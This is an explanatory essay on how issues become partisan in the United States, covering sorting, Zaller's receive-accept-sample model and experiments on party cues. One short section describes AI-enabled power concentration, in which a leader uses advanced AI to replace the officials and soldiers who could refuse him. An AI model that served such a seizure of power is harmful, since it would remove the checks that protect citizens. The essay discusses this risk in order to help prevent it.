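# How new issues become partisan: party leaders' cues, climate change, COVID-19 and AI-enabled power concentration

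## What does it mean for an issue to become partisan?

An issue is partisan when most supporters of one party hold one view of it and most supporters of the other party hold the opposite view. Abortion and climate change are now partisan issues in the United States, but neither began that way. As late as 1970, the Senate passed major amendments to the Clean Air Act without a single vote against. Political scientists who study such changes ask how party and opinion came to match, and how much party leaders contributed.

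Researchers call the people who lead public opinion "elites", a term that implies nothing about wealth or merit. An elite is a politician, party leader, activist, expert or commentator whose public statements reach many people. The political scientist Morris Fiorina speaks of a "political class" of office seekers, donors, activists and partisan media commentators. Such people are unusual, and only 2 or 3 percent of eligible voters did any work for a campaign in 2016, according to a Hoover Institution summary of his work.

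A party cue is information about which party, or which party's leader, supports or opposes a position. A Republican who hears that Republican senators oppose a bill has received an in-party cue. If she hears that Democratic senators support it, she has received an out-party cue. She may turn against the bill for that reason alone, which researchers call backlash. A consensus cue is information that leaders of both parties take the same position.

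How partisan an issue has become is usually measured by the partisan gap, which is the difference in percentage points between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who hold a view. In 2015 the polling firm Gallup found that 89 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans expected global warming to happen within their lifetime, a gap of 52 points. Guber (2017), in *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change*, cites these figures as mirroring the division in Washington. On an unsorted issue the gap is close to zero because supporters of both parties hold each position in similar proportions, though people within each party may still disagree fiercely.

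### Two hundred people and one policy

Suppose a town has 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans, and a pollster asks all of them about a policy twice, some years apart.

| | Democrats in support | Republicans in support | Total support | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 120 of 200 | 0 points |
| Later | 90 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 120 of 200 | 60 points |

Overall support for the policy in the town was 60 percent both times, so a newspaper that printed only that figure would miss the change. The change matters a great deal to the town's politicians. At the start, a Republican politician who voted for the policy had most Republicans behind him. Later, the same vote would go against the views of 70 percent of them.

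The gap between the parties can also widen while total support rises. If 95 Democrats and 65 Republicans had supported the policy at the second poll, total support would have risen to 160 and the gap to 30 points, making the policy both more popular and more partisan. A growing gap therefore doesn't prove that a cause is losing support, and an issue can become partisan even while majority support holds steady.

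### Sorting, polarized opinion and dislike

The town went through sorting, the process by which people's party membership and their position on an issue come to match. Journalists often call this polarization, which can also mean two quite different changes.

Opinion polarizes when people move from the middle of the scale toward its ends. If the 120 supporters and 80 opponents in the first poll had all held their views mildly, and all held the same views strongly by the second poll, opinion in the town would have polarized. But 60 people in each party would still support the policy, and the partisan gap would still be zero.

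Affective polarization is dislike and distrust of the other party's supporters, whatever the issue. In 2012, the political scientists Iyengar, Sood and Lelkes described it as partisans' tendency to "dislike, even loathe, their opponents" (quoted in Bergeron Boutin). It too could rise in the town even if nobody changed their view of the policy.

Levendusky (2009) argued in *The Partisan Sort* that the American public had mainly sorted into parties by ideology, with only a small minority of voters becoming more extreme. In the 1970s both parties had strong liberal and conservative wings, but as politicians in Washington moved apart, liberals increasingly became Democrats and conservatives Republicans. Fiorina largely agrees. He finds that the parties in Congress began to sort in the late 1950s or earlier, while the electorate showed little sign of sorting until the 1980s. This order is what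 one would expect if the process runs from the top down, though it cannot prove on its own that leaders caused it. Ordinary voters are also much less well sorted than the political class. In the 2016 American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey, one-fifth of people who called themselves strong Democrats were pro-life and one-third of strong Republicans were pro-choice.

Other scholars, including Alan Abramowitz and Kyle Saunders, argue that the public itself is deeply divided. Baldassarri and Gelman (2008) pointed out in *Partisans without Constraint* that the two sides disagree partly because they group the data differently. Researchers who look at the whole population, or compare social groups such as the young and the old, find growing division on only a few questions, while those who compare Democrats with Republicans find it on many. These findings can both be true,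 as in the town, where total opinion did not change but the parties moved 60 points apart.

The three processes affect one another. Mason (2015) argued that sorting had increased social polarization, the hostility between the two camps, more than it had made people's positions more extreme. The influence may also run the other way. *How Affective Polarization Shapes Americans' Political Beliefs*, a study of responses to COVID-19, used a measure of hostility that the pandemic could not have caused. Hostility toward the other party had little effect on beliefs about matters that were already political, but it politicized matters that had seemed neutral. If that result holds beyond the pandemic, a new issue is more likely to become partisan when the parties' supporters already dislike each other, even if the issue has no obvious connection with their past disputes.

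### Changing one's mind or changing one's party

The town could have reached its second poll in two ways. In conversion, people keep their party and change their view to fit it. In this case, 30 Democrats who opposed the policy come to support it, and 30 Republicans who supported it come to oppose it. In party switching, people keep their view and change their party to fit it, so 30 Republicans who supported the policy become Democrats, and 30 Democrats who opposed it become Republicans. Each party still has 100 members, and the result is the same as under conversion, with 90 Democrats and 30 Republicans supporting the policy.

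Ordinary polls cannot distinguish these histories, because each poll samples different people and both histories produce the same totals. A panel survey, in which researchers question the same people repeatedly, would show 60 people with new opinions in one case and 60 people with new parties in the other. (In a real electorate, the gap can also widen without any individual changing, because some voters die and others come of age between polls.) The difference matters for any claim about the power of leaders, because party loyalty changes people's opinions of the policy when they convert, whereas people who switch change parties because of the policy and keep the same opinion of it.

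Levendusky used panels from the American National Election Study to examine people whose party and ideology came into line between 1994 and 1996. Of these people, 75 percent had changed their ideological label (liberal or conservative), 9 percent had changed their party and 16 percent had changed both, according to his *On-Line Appendix for The Partisan Sort* (2009). He also followed what he called cross-pressured partisans, who disagreed with their own party's leaders on an issue, such as Republicans who wanted more government spending. The percentages below show what these partisans did between 1992 and 1994 (between 1992 and 1996 for the question on job discrimination). Most of the rest changed both their party and their view.

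| Issue | Moved view toward party | Moved party toward view | Changed neither | Moved further out of step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government services and spending | 35 | 14 | 5 | 29 |
| Guaranteed jobs | 31 | 10 | 10 | 26 |
| Defense spending | 30 | 9 | 15 | 26 |
| Aid to minorities | 27 | 12 | 20 | 22 |
| Job discrimination against gay people | 23 | 18 | 15 | 26 |
| Abortion | 14 | 22 | 30 | 21 |

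On every issue except abortion, more people moved their view toward their party's than moved toward the party that shared their view. The exact ratios are less certain, because the last column shows that between a fifth and three-tenths of these people moved further out of step, which party loyalty does not explain. Survey answers vary by chance from one interview to the next, and since Levendusky began with people who had given an out-of-step answer, chance alone would bring some of them back into line. People also tend to answer questions about their party more consistently than questions about spending, so chance movement will look like conversion more often than like switching. Conversion is well ahead of switching on spending and jobs, but some of that lead is probably noise.

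Abortion is different, and Levendusky suspected this was because nearly everyone already had an opinion on it. In 1992, fewer than 1 percent of respondents had no answer to the abortion question, compared with 15 percent for the question on services and spending. School busing in the 1970s, which sent children to schools outside their neighborhood to achieve racial integration, was similar. The 1972 Democratic platform supported busing, but 71 percent of Democrats in that year's survey gave the most conservative answer available, and the largest group of Democratic opponents continued to disagree with the party. Democratic leaders were themselves divided on busing, however, so it is unclear from this case whether voters' opinions were too firm to change or the cue was too weak to change them.

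Killian and Wilcox found direct evidence of party switching over abortion. In several short panels, pro-life Democrats were significantly more likely than other Democrats to become Republicans, while pro-choice Republicans showed no matching tendency to leave their party. Using a longer panel, from 1982 to 1997, they measured a cumulative effect of abortion attitudes on party affiliation that a two- or four-year study would largely miss. Much of the evidence for conversion comes from short panels, which may understate slow drift between parties.

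*Party Polarization and Party Structuring of Policy Attitudes* found both routes in panels from the 1950s, 1970s and 1990s. When leaders had divided on an issue and party supporters knew it, some supporters changed their party and others changed their view. Wright and Birkhead (2014), in *The Macro Sort of the State Electorates*, found that over half a century the American states had changed party to match their ideology, the reverse of what most studies of individuals report. The two findings can both be true, because a state's electorate also changes as people move, die and reach voting age. Within a few years, on issues where people have no firm opinion yet, they seem to change their view more often than their party. Over decades, and on issues people care about deeply, party switching deserves more weight than it usually gets.

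### One issue or a whole domain

So far the town has had only one policy to argue about. Real parties take positions on hundreds, so sorting can be narrow or broad. Issue sorting is a match between party and opinion on a single question, such as a particular tax, while domain sorting is a match across a set of related questions, such as those about race or the economy.

Baldassarri and Gelman illustrated why breadth matters with an imaginary population split evenly between people who prefer green and people who prefer yellow, and also between people who prefer circles and people who prefer triangles. If the two tastes are unrelated, a quarter of the population falls into each of the four combinations, and everyone agrees about shape with half of the people who disagree with them about color. If the tastes line up perfectly, half the population wants green circles, the other half wants yellow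 triangles, and the two camps have nothing in common. In both cases, the population is evenly split on both color and shape.

Baldassarri and Gelman then measured the correlation between party and opinion on 47 issues from national surveys between 1972 and 2004. On a scale where 0 means that party does not predict a person's view and 1 means that it predicts it perfectly, the correlation averaged about 0.17 and rose by about 0.05 per decade. It rose fastest for federal spending on the environment. The correlation between views on different issues rose much more slowly, by about 0.02 per decade in an earlier version of the study. Voters had learned which party matched each of their views, but their view on one issue was still a weak predictor of their views on others. In the 2004 survey, 85 percent of Republicans either did not call themselves conservative or took a non-conservative position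 on at least one of abortion, affirmative action and health insurance.

That finding is now dated. The sociologist Austin Kozlowski later found, according to a summary by the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that Americans increasingly hold consistently liberal or conservative views across economic, social, racial and foreign policy. In *The Political Dynamics of Partisan Polarization*, Schmidt, Carmines and Sniderman (2025) argue that the Republicans and Democrats who have polarized over the last twenty years have done so by domain rather than issue by issue. The parties polarized at different times, though. On race, Republicans polarized early and thoroughly, while many Democrats stayed neutral or even conservative until recently.

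Domain sorting could make a new issue partisan before party leaders take opposite sides on it. People may only need to see the issue as part of a domain they already know, such as business regulation or national security, and take their party's usual side in that domain. If people instead sort one issue at a time, a new issue can stay unsorted until leaders take opposite sides on it.

### AI-enabled power concentration

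AI-enabled power concentration means a person or small group uses advanced AI to gain or keep power that others can no longer check. The person might be a head of government, a military commander or the head of a company. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and employees, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems could do these people's work, their refusal would matter less.

People who want to prevent AI-enabled power concentration have a particular reason to care whether it becomes a partisan issue. Anyone in a position to seize such power in the United States is likely to have ties to one party, and the checks on that person depend partly on legislators, judges, officials and voters from the same party. If the policy in the town example is a limit on what a leader may do with AI, 120 of the 200 residents still support it after sorting. But if the leader is a Republican, 70 of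 the town's 100 Republicans, whose disapproval he has most reason to fear, now oppose the limit. A party that adopted the issue might pass strong rules while it governed, which is a real advantage. But its opponents could repeal them after the next election, and its own supporters might lose interest in the rules once they restrained their own side.

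## How do people come to adopt their party's position?

Most people don't read bills or watch committee hearings. They hear that a president, a senator or a commentator supports or opposes a policy, and many end up agreeing with their own side. The most influential account of how this happens is in political scientist John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He called it the receive-accept-sample model, after the three steps between a politician's speech and a voter's answer in a poll.

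### Receiving, accepting and sampling

A person receives a message if she comes across it and understands it. This depends mainly on how closely she follows politics, which Zaller called political awareness and measured with factual questions. But a message that leaders repeat for months reaches even people who ignore the news.

Once a person has received a political message, she may accept or reject it. She is more likely to accept it if it fits her party loyalty and values, but she can resist it on those grounds only if she notices a conflict. *The RAS Model* (Dobrzynska and Blais, 2005) treats this as Zaller's main contribution. A Republican who hears a good argument for a carbon tax without knowing that Democrats are behind it may well be persuaded. A Republican who follows politics closely will recognize the source and discount the argument. People who pay attention to politics are therefore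 more likely to hear the other party's leaders, but less likely to believe them.

Zaller thought that people seldom have a finished opinion on a policy. They hold considerations for and against it, and when an interviewer asks for their view, they average the ones that come to mind at that moment, a step called sampling, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. Someone may give different answers in March and October without having thought about the policy in between, which is one reason panel surveys contain so much random movement.

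The chance that a message adds to a person's considerations is the chance that she receives it multiplied by the chance that she accepts it.

### A worked example

Suppose Democratic leaders support a new policy, Republican leaders oppose it, and both publicize their positions equally. The probabilities below are invented, but they follow Zaller's assumptions that people who pay more attention to politics receive more messages and are better at spotting and rejecting those from the other party.

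| Attention to politics | Chance of receiving a message | Chance of accepting it from own party | Chance of accepting it from other party | Pull of own party | Pull of other party | Net pull toward own party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.63 |

For inattentive people, the pull of their own party is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and that of the other party is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so the two nearly cancel out. For highly attentive people, the same calculation gives 0.72 and 0.09.

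If people who accept only one party's message take that party's side, and those who accept both or neither split evenly, the partisan gap at each level of attention equals the net pull. The gaps are then 4, 25 and 63 points.

Suppose the leaders of both parties support the policy. Everyone who receives the message has heard it from their own side, so they accept it at a rate of 0.8, and the rest again split evenly. The table compares the two cases.

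| Attention to politics | Leaders united: support in each party | Leaders divided: Democrats in support | Leaders divided: Republicans in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 58% | 52% | 48% |
| Middle | 70% | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| High | 86% | 81.5% | 18.5% |

When leaders agree, support rises in both parties, most of all among attentive people, and the gap between them stays at zero. Zaller called this the mainstream effect. When leaders disagree, the attentive people who would have been the policy's most reliable supporters become the most divided group, which he called the polarization effect. His chapter *The mainstream and polarization effects* opens with President Nixon's surprise decision in 1971 to impose wage and price controls. Commentators across the political spectrum welcomed the decision at once, although it was a major departure from his administration's policy.

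Inattentive people can still divide later, if the dispute becomes prominent and familiar enough. If their chance of receiving each message rises from 0.2 to 0.8, and they learn enough about the parties' positions that their chance of accepting the other party's message is only 0.3, their net pull becomes 0.8 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.40. The gap grows from 4 points to 40. A poll taken early in a dispute can therefore show little division in the public as a whole even though its most attentive members have already split.

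The other party's influence is greatest, at 0.15, among moderately informed people, who hear its message but know too little to reject it reliably.

### How well does the model fit?

Public opinion on the Vietnam War is the hardest evidence to explain without party cues. In 1964 leaders of both parties backed the use of force, and the Senate authorized it by passing the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution 88 to 2. Over the next two years, moderately informed liberals became more supportive of the war while highly informed liberals turned against it. Zaller (2012) explains in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* that the loud pro-war message reached both groups, while the newer and quieter antiwar message reached only the highly informed. It is hard to see why the two groups would have moved in opposite directions if liberals had simply been reasoning from their own values.

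Opinion on the federal budget deficit also depends on party. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the deficit a very important problem in December 2007, when George W. Bush was president, but less likely in December 2011, when Barack Obama was. The gap was widest among the best informed both times. Informed people also hold combinations of opinions that have no obvious logical connection. Zaller looked at the quarter of registered voters in a 2008 survey who knew most about politics. Among those who wanted higher taxes on the rich, 84 percent also wanted few or no restrictions on abortion, compared with 27 percent of the others in that quarter. Party is the simpler explanation, though some common value might lie behind both opinions.

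Zaller's model did less well in a direct test. Dobrzynska and Blais used a survey that interviewed 3,609 Canadians, about 80 a day for 47 days, during the 1988 election. The Conservatives supported a free trade agreement with the United States, and the Liberals and New Democrats opposed it. The researchers counted respondents as having received the parties' messages if they knew which parties wanted closer ties with the United States, a stand-in for knowing where the parties stood on the agreement. As Zaller would expect, 65 percent of the most aware third knew this, compared with 30 percent of the least aware third.

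But among people who had received the messages, the more aware were no more likely to side with their own party or values. Voters inclined against the agreement moved away from it during the campaign, and the least aware moved at least as far as the most aware. Their estimated probability of supporting it fell by 0.66, compared with 0.55 among the most aware. Dobrzynska and Blais note that a review of thirteen other cases found similar results. A defender of Zaller could reply that this campaign was so intense that everyone knew which side their party was on. Dobrzynska and Blais concede the point but find it troubling, because almost any result can be made to fit Zaller's theory by deciding afterwards how intense and how familiar the messages were.

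The pattern in the worked example holds despite their finding. If everyone who hears the other party's message accepts it at a rate of 0.1, whatever their level of attention, the net pulls become 0.14, 0.35 and 0.63. Attentive people still divide most because they hear more messages, and this difference in exposure, the best-supported part of the model, is enough to produce the pattern.

Zaller still thinks his model explains how party leaders shape survey answers, but he no longer thinks those answers make up most of public opinion. One of his examples is a study of abortion attitudes by Achen and Bartels. They found that among the best-informed people, the correlation between party and abortion attitudes rose from 0.04 in 1982 to 0.36 in 1997. They concluded that women, who tended to know and care more about the issue, were more likely than men to change party rather than change their view.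 The worked example leaves out the possibility that an attentive person who dislikes her party's message will leave the party.

Leaders also choose their messages with voters in mind. John F. Kennedy privately doubted that the United States could stay in Vietnam, but he believed that voters would remove him if he let Vietnam fall to communism, even though polls at the time did not show that voters were so committed to preventing it. When leaders say what they think their supporters will later want to hear, some of the agreement between them comes from the supporters, so the amount of agreement overstates the leaders' influence.

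### Shortcut, loyalty or signal

Zaller's model describes who hears and accepts a party's message, but does little to explain why the party's name makes a message more acceptable. Political scientists have offered three explanations, which lead to different predictions.

People who lack the time or knowledge to judge a policy themselves may use their party's position as a shortcut. In 1988, Californians voted on five complicated ballot measures about insurance. Arthur Lupia found that voters who knew little about the measures, but knew what the insurance industry wanted, voted much like people who had studied them. A voter who usually agrees with her party can use its endorsement in the same way.

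Another view is that people follow their party out of group loyalty. *The American Voter* (1960), a founding study of party attachment, described this attachment as a perceptual screen through which people see mainly what favors their own side. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. A loyal Democrat who learns that her party supports a bill wants the bill to be good, so she accepts weak arguments for it and looks hard for faults in the arguments against it. She may think about the bill at length and still reach the conclusion she wanted.

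An endorsement may also be credible evidence of what a policy will do. Party leaders have staff and expert advisers, so a voter who shares their goals can reasonably give weight to their support. If a senator who has always defended the oil industry endorses a drilling limit, his supporters learn something about the limit, because he had reasons to oppose it.

| | Shortcut | Group loyalty | Signal about effects |
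|---|---|---|---|
| Who should follow the party most | People who know little about the policy | People most attached to the party | People who trust the leaders and are unsure what the policy will do |
| Effect of giving people details of the policy | Party matters less | Party matters about as much, because people read the details to suit it | Party matters less if the details settle what the policy will do |
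| Effect of an endorsement that nobody expected | About the same as any other | Weaker, if the leader seems disloyal | Stronger |

Ordinary polls are poor at separating these explanations. The widest gaps appear among well-informed people, but this doesn't rule out the shortcut account, because uninformed people may not know their party's position and so can't use it as a shortcut. The reversal on the deficit could reflect loyalty, or a Democrat could honestly believe that a deficit under a president she trusts will do less harm. Researchers have therefore tested the shortcut account with experiments in which everyone receives the endorsement but only some people receive details of the policy.

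Researchers can also change people's motives directly. In *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion*, Bolsen, Druckman and Cook asked people about an energy law and encouraged some of them to form an accurate opinion. This encouragement changed how much party loyalty shaped their views. Telling people that some members of each party supported the law also changed this, but telling them that the two parties had reached a consensus did not. If people used endorsements only as a substitute for knowledge, encouraging them to be accurate should make little difference. The result suggests that loyalty is at least part of the explanation, though most people get weaker prompts to be accurate in daily life.

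These explanations also differ on how strongly people hold the opinions they adopt. Zaller discusses work by Gabriel Lenz, who found that presidents and presidential candidates can lead their supporters to new positions on major issues. But voters who changed their minds during a campaign did not then vote based on the new position. The cases were few and covered a short time. Still, people who adopt their party's view out of loyalty may repeat it to a pollster and do little else about it. In Zaller's view, people often accept such opinions in exchange for allies on the issue they really care about.

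### When the other party's support repels

In the worked example, a person who rejects the other party's message stays where she was, so the example leaves out backlash.

Suppose that only Democratic leaders have spoken about a policy, and they support it. Of 100 highly attentive Republicans, 90 hear them. If 10 percent of those 90 are persuaded and the rest ignore the message, the policy gains only 9 supporters. But if another 30 percent turn against the policy because Democrats want it, the policy also loses 27 supporters. The Democratic leaders have then reduced support for the policy among these Republicans and opened a partisan gap before any Republican leader has taken a position.

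Both the loyalty and the signal accounts can explain this backlash. If loyalty drives it, a Republican wants to stand apart from people she dislikes, and the backlash should grow as hostility between the parties grows. If signals drive it, she reasons that Democratic leaders want different things from government than she does, so a policy they like is probably bad for her. The backlash should then shrink once she learns what the policy does.

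Backlash against the other party is hard to distinguish from loyalty to one's own. A Republican who hears that Democrats support a bill will often infer that Republicans oppose it, and she may be following that assumed Republican position. To rule this out, an experiment has to tell people where both parties stand, or use an issue on which they know their own party has taken no side. Researchers have tested for backlash in experiments on climate change, for example.

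### Endorsements against arguments

In *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) asked when a party's endorsement outweighs a good argument. They ran two survey experiments, one on drilling for oil and gas and one on the DREAM Act, a bill to give legal status to some immigrants who had arrived as children. Everyone outside a control group read one argument for the policy and one against it. Each argument was either strong or weak, based on the researchers' earlier tests.

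They also varied what people read about the parties. One group read nothing about them. A second read that Republicans in Congress tended to support drilling and Democrats tended to oppose it, but that the parties were not far apart and each had members on both sides. A third read that the parties were very far apart and that most members of each party agreed with one another. The immigration experiment used the same three versions, with Democrats in favor and Republicans opposed.

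People who read nothing about the parties sided with the stronger argument. Those who read a mild description of party differences followed their party when the two arguments were equally good, but otherwise still moved toward the stronger one. Those who read that the parties were polarized followed their own party even when it had the weaker argument, and they were more confident in the opinions they formed this way.

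The mild and polarized versions gave the parties the same positions but described the division between them differently. News coverage that presents an issue as a fight between two united parties could therefore make people less responsive to argument even when no politician has changed position. However, the polarized version described the parties as both far apart and internally united, so the experiment cannot show which of these descriptions mattered. Both issues were also already in dispute, and many respondents probably had some idea of where their party stood. The results might be different for an issue that people have never connected with a party.

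### From leaders to activists to voters

These experiments measured opinion minutes after people read a few paragraphs. Edward Carmines and James Stimson studied the same process over decades in *Issue Evolution* (1989), using race as their example.

In the 1950s, a voter who cared about civil rights had no clear reason to prefer either party. The Democrats included northern liberals and southern segregationists, and Republicans in Congress supported civil rights at least as often as Democrats did. Carmines and Stimson found that Congress changed first. The 1958 elections brought liberal northern Democrats into the Senate. In 1964, the Republican presidential candidate, Barry Goldwater, voted against the Civil Rights Act, which his Democratic opponent, Lyndon Johnson, signed into law.

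Party activists followed. After 1964, Democratic campaign workers and donors became clearly more liberal on race than Republican ones, partly because different people now volunteered. Carmines and Stimson thought activists made the difference between the parties visible to ordinary voters, who are more likely to meet a local campaign worker than a senator. Voters came to see that the parties disagreed, developed feelings about it, and gradually changed their party or their views on race so that the two matched. Their response began with a jump around 1964 and continued slowly for years as younger voters replaced older ones. This pattern differs from both a single election that remakes the parties at once and a shock that soon wears off.

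Carmines and Stimson thought that few issues get this far, and that most fade or remain the concern of specialists. They had earlier distinguished "hard" issues, which require technical knowledge, from "easy" ones, which people can react to instinctively. An issue that stays hard is unlikely to reorganize the parties, because most voters never form a view of it. But an issue can change from one kind to the other. Guber argues that climate change began as a hard issue and became an easy one for many people, whose reactions to it are now familiar, stable and symbolic.

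Other scholars dispute where the sequence begins. Zaller argues that activists moved first on abortion. In his account, feminists won a place in the Democratic coalition despite resistance from union leaders and some civil rights leaders, and from 1976 they could ensure that the party nominated pro-choice candidates for president. Religious conservatives gained similar influence over Republican presidential nominations in the 1980s and congressional nominations in the 1990s. The parties offered voters a clear choice only after these changes. Zaller now gives a similar account of civil rights, in which the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People and labor leaders worked together to gain representation in the Democratic Party. Eric Schickler's *Racial Realignment* (2016) traces the parties' change on civil rights to the 1930s and 1940s, when northern Democratic voters and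 state parties were already moving toward civil rights while the party's national leaders avoided the subject.

Schickler's evidence is a serious problem for the claim that national leaders started the process on race, since some voters had moved about twenty years before the votes in Congress that Carmines and Stimson emphasize. It is less of a problem for the later part of their sequence, because most voters saw no clear difference between the parties on race until national leaders gave them one in 1964, and the large shift in public opinion came after that. For a new issue, the earliest signs of division may therefore appear among the activists and organized groups who influence nominations, before votes in Congress or national polls show a partisan gap.

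## How strongly do party cues move opinion?

A single party cue usually moves the party's supporters by between 3 and 15 points on a 100-point scale, though one experiment produced a shift of nearly 50. The broadest test, by Clifford, Leeper and Rainey, covered 48 policy issues. People who learned their party's position were about 8 percentage points more likely to agree with it than people who received no cue, according to *Party over Pocketbook?* (Slothuus and Bisgaard, 2021). On issues where most people already knew the parties' positions, the effect was about 3 points.

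### The welfare experiment

In *Party Over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen gave committed liberal and conservative students an invented newspaper report about a state welfare plan. In one version, the plan paid a family with one child almost $800 a month and added full medical insurance, food stamps, job training and college tuition. In the other, it paid $250 a month for up to eighteen months and offered little else. No American state had a program more generous than the first or harsher than the second.

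The report also stated either that 95 percent of House Democrats and 10 percent of House Republicans supported the plan or the reverse, and it quoted a politician from each party. Students then rated the plan from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favor).

| Plan and supporters | Liberal students | Conservative students |
|---|---|---|
| Generous plan, Democrats in favor | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Harsh plan, Democrats in favor | 5.70 | 3.00 |
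| Generous plan, Republicans in favor | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Harsh plan, Republicans in favor | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Liberals liked the harsh plan with Democratic support much better than the generous plan with Republican support. On average across the two plans, switching which party backed a plan moved liberals by 2.3 points (39 percent of the scale's length) and conservatives by 2.8 points (47 percent). The students seemed unaware of this effect. When Cohen asked what had shaped their opinion, they rated the details of the plan at 5.7 out of 7 and the beliefs of the typical Democrat or Republican at 3.3.

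Liberals in a second experiment could tell the plans apart. Those who read nothing about the parties rated the generous plan at 4.75 and the harsh one at 3.31. The preference reversed among those who also read about the parties. The harsh plan scored 5.00 with Democratic support, and the generous plan scored 3.20 with Republican support.

Several features of the design made a large effect likely. Cohen chose students with strong party ties and strong feelings about welfare, and the first experiment had only 72 usable responses. Nobody could have heard of the plan before, and each party was almost unanimous in supporting or opposing it. Cohen also compared a plan that the student's own party supported with one that it opposed, which should give roughly twice the effect of comparing a cue with no cue. The quotations gave students arguments as well as cues.

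To test how much the quotations mattered, Cohen showed 29 more liberals only the percentages. Their support for the generous plan was 5.20 without party information and 4.07 when they read that Democrats opposed it. That difference of 1.1 points, or 19 percent of the scale, is still large but much closer to other researchers' estimates.

### Following Trump in both directions

Barber and Pope (2019), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, ran a similar test with a real politician. Donald Trump had made both liberal and conservative policy statements, so they could attribute either kind of position to him. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, people who knew little about politics and self-described conservatives were the most likely to follow him in either direction. The conservatives are the most surprising of these groups, because some of them accepted liberal policies when told that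 a Republican president supported them.

Barber and Pope repeated the test after the 2018 elections with 978 people and 20 issues (*Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, 2023). Learning that Trump held the liberal position moved Republicans by 11 to 16 percent of the scale, depending on how much they cared about the issue. Barber and Pope acknowledge that they cannot separate loyalty to Trump from loyalty to his party.

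In these experiments, researchers showed the cue directly to the people meant to see it. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz used panel surveys to look for the same process in real politics. He found that voters more often adopted the view of a politician they already supported than switched to a politician who shared theirs. These panels are better at showing which change came first than at measuring the effect of a single cue, because voters hear many other messages between interviews.

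### When a party changes sides

Parties rarely reverse their position on a major issue, and when they do, researchers have usually not measured opinion beforehand. In Denmark, however, two political scientists began a five-wave panel survey after the financial crisis, hoping that parties would change their positions on welfare. In 2010 and 2011, major parties surprised political observers by announcing that they would halve the length of time people could receive unemployment benefits and abolish a popular early retirement program. The Liberal Party, the prime minister's party, changed its position on both issues, as Aarhus University's *When parties change their position, voters follow* explains.

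In the surveys reported in *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World* (Slothuus and Bisgaard, 2021), supporters of the parties that had switched moved about 15 percentage points toward the new position, compared with similar people whose party had not changed. They went from opposing the cuts to supporting them, and the shift lasted. Many voters might one day need the benefits being cut, so the stakes were higher than in most experiments.

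Slothuus and Bisgaard conclude that experiments may underestimate the influence of parties. But when a party reverses its position, it also explains why, and Danish voters heard those explanations during an economic downturn. The 15 points therefore measure a party's whole effort to persuade its supporters, whereas most experiments measure the effect of a sentence or two. Nemčok, Wass and Vesa found in *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State* that Finnish voters' preferences also shifted in response to welfare reforms that their own parties had initiated.

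The main evidence on the other side comes from Norway. For *Do Voters Follow?*, Nordø (2020) surveyed the same 892 people four times about a ban on street begging. The Conservative Party, the Progress Party and the Center Party supported a ban, while five other parties did not. The issue received little attention during the first survey and a great deal by the last. The table shows average support on a scale from 0 to 100.

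| | November 2013 | June 2014 | October 2014 | March 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters of parties for a ban | 83 | 79 | 78 | 72 |
| Voters of parties against a ban | 61 | 58 | 55 | 45 |

Support for a ban fell in both groups as the debate grew. If party cues had been the main influence, it should have risen among voters of the parties that favored a ban. The gap between the groups widened by 5 points in these averages, and by about 7 in Nordø's statistical model, because support fell faster among voters of the parties against a ban. Some voters of the parties in favor may already have been as favorable to a ban as they were likely to become.

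In February 2015, Norway's Center Party abruptly withdrew its support for a national ban on begging. Critics had spent two weeks attacking the proposal, especially a provision that many people thought would punish Norwegians who helped beggars out of kindness. Support for a ban then fell by 9.6 points among Center Party voters, but it also fell by 6.9 points among voters of the other two parties that favored one. The 2.7-point difference could easily be due to chance.

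This is a weak test, though, because it included only 71 Center Party voters. The p-value that Nordø reports implies a margin of error of about 6 or 7 points, so the true effect could have been as large as 9 points, but probably not 15. The government also dropped the proposal before the final survey, so voters of the other two parties had seen their own leaders abandon it. Even so, the parallel fall suggests that objections to the policy reached voters regardless of party, and that party cues added only a few points.

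### Cues in ordinary news

Most party-cue experiments state a party's position in one clear sentence. In a real news story, readers may have to find that position among details of the proposal, its cost and its critics. Skytte (2025), in *The effect of real-news party cues*, prepared two versions of each of 70 real articles about political proposals, one with party cues and one without. In survey experiments with representative samples totaling 12,177 Americans, the cues had mostly modest effects on opinion.

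This is probably the best evidence on what happens when someone reads one ordinary article. It may miss part of the parties' influence, because a reader can sometimes guess who supports a proposal when the article leaves that out, or may already know the parties' positions. If she already knows them, she learns the same thing from both versions of the article.

John Bullock's *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011) reported two experiments in which information about a policy affected people's attitudes at least as much as party cues did. Bullock also noted that people rarely have such information in daily life.

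The table puts the main estimates on a rough common scale. Some figures are percentages of people and others are percentages of an answer scale, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Movement, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen, first experiment | Own party in favor or against | 39 to 47 |
| Cohen, percentages only | Own party against, or no cue | 19 |
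| Slothuus and Bisgaard, Danish welfare | Supporters of parties that did or didn't switch | 15 |
| Barber and Pope, Republicans only | Liberal cue from Trump, or no cue | 11 to 16 |
| Clifford, Leeper and Rainey | Own party's position, or no cue | 8 |
| Nordø | Growth of the gap between two groups of voters | 7 |

### Why the estimates differ

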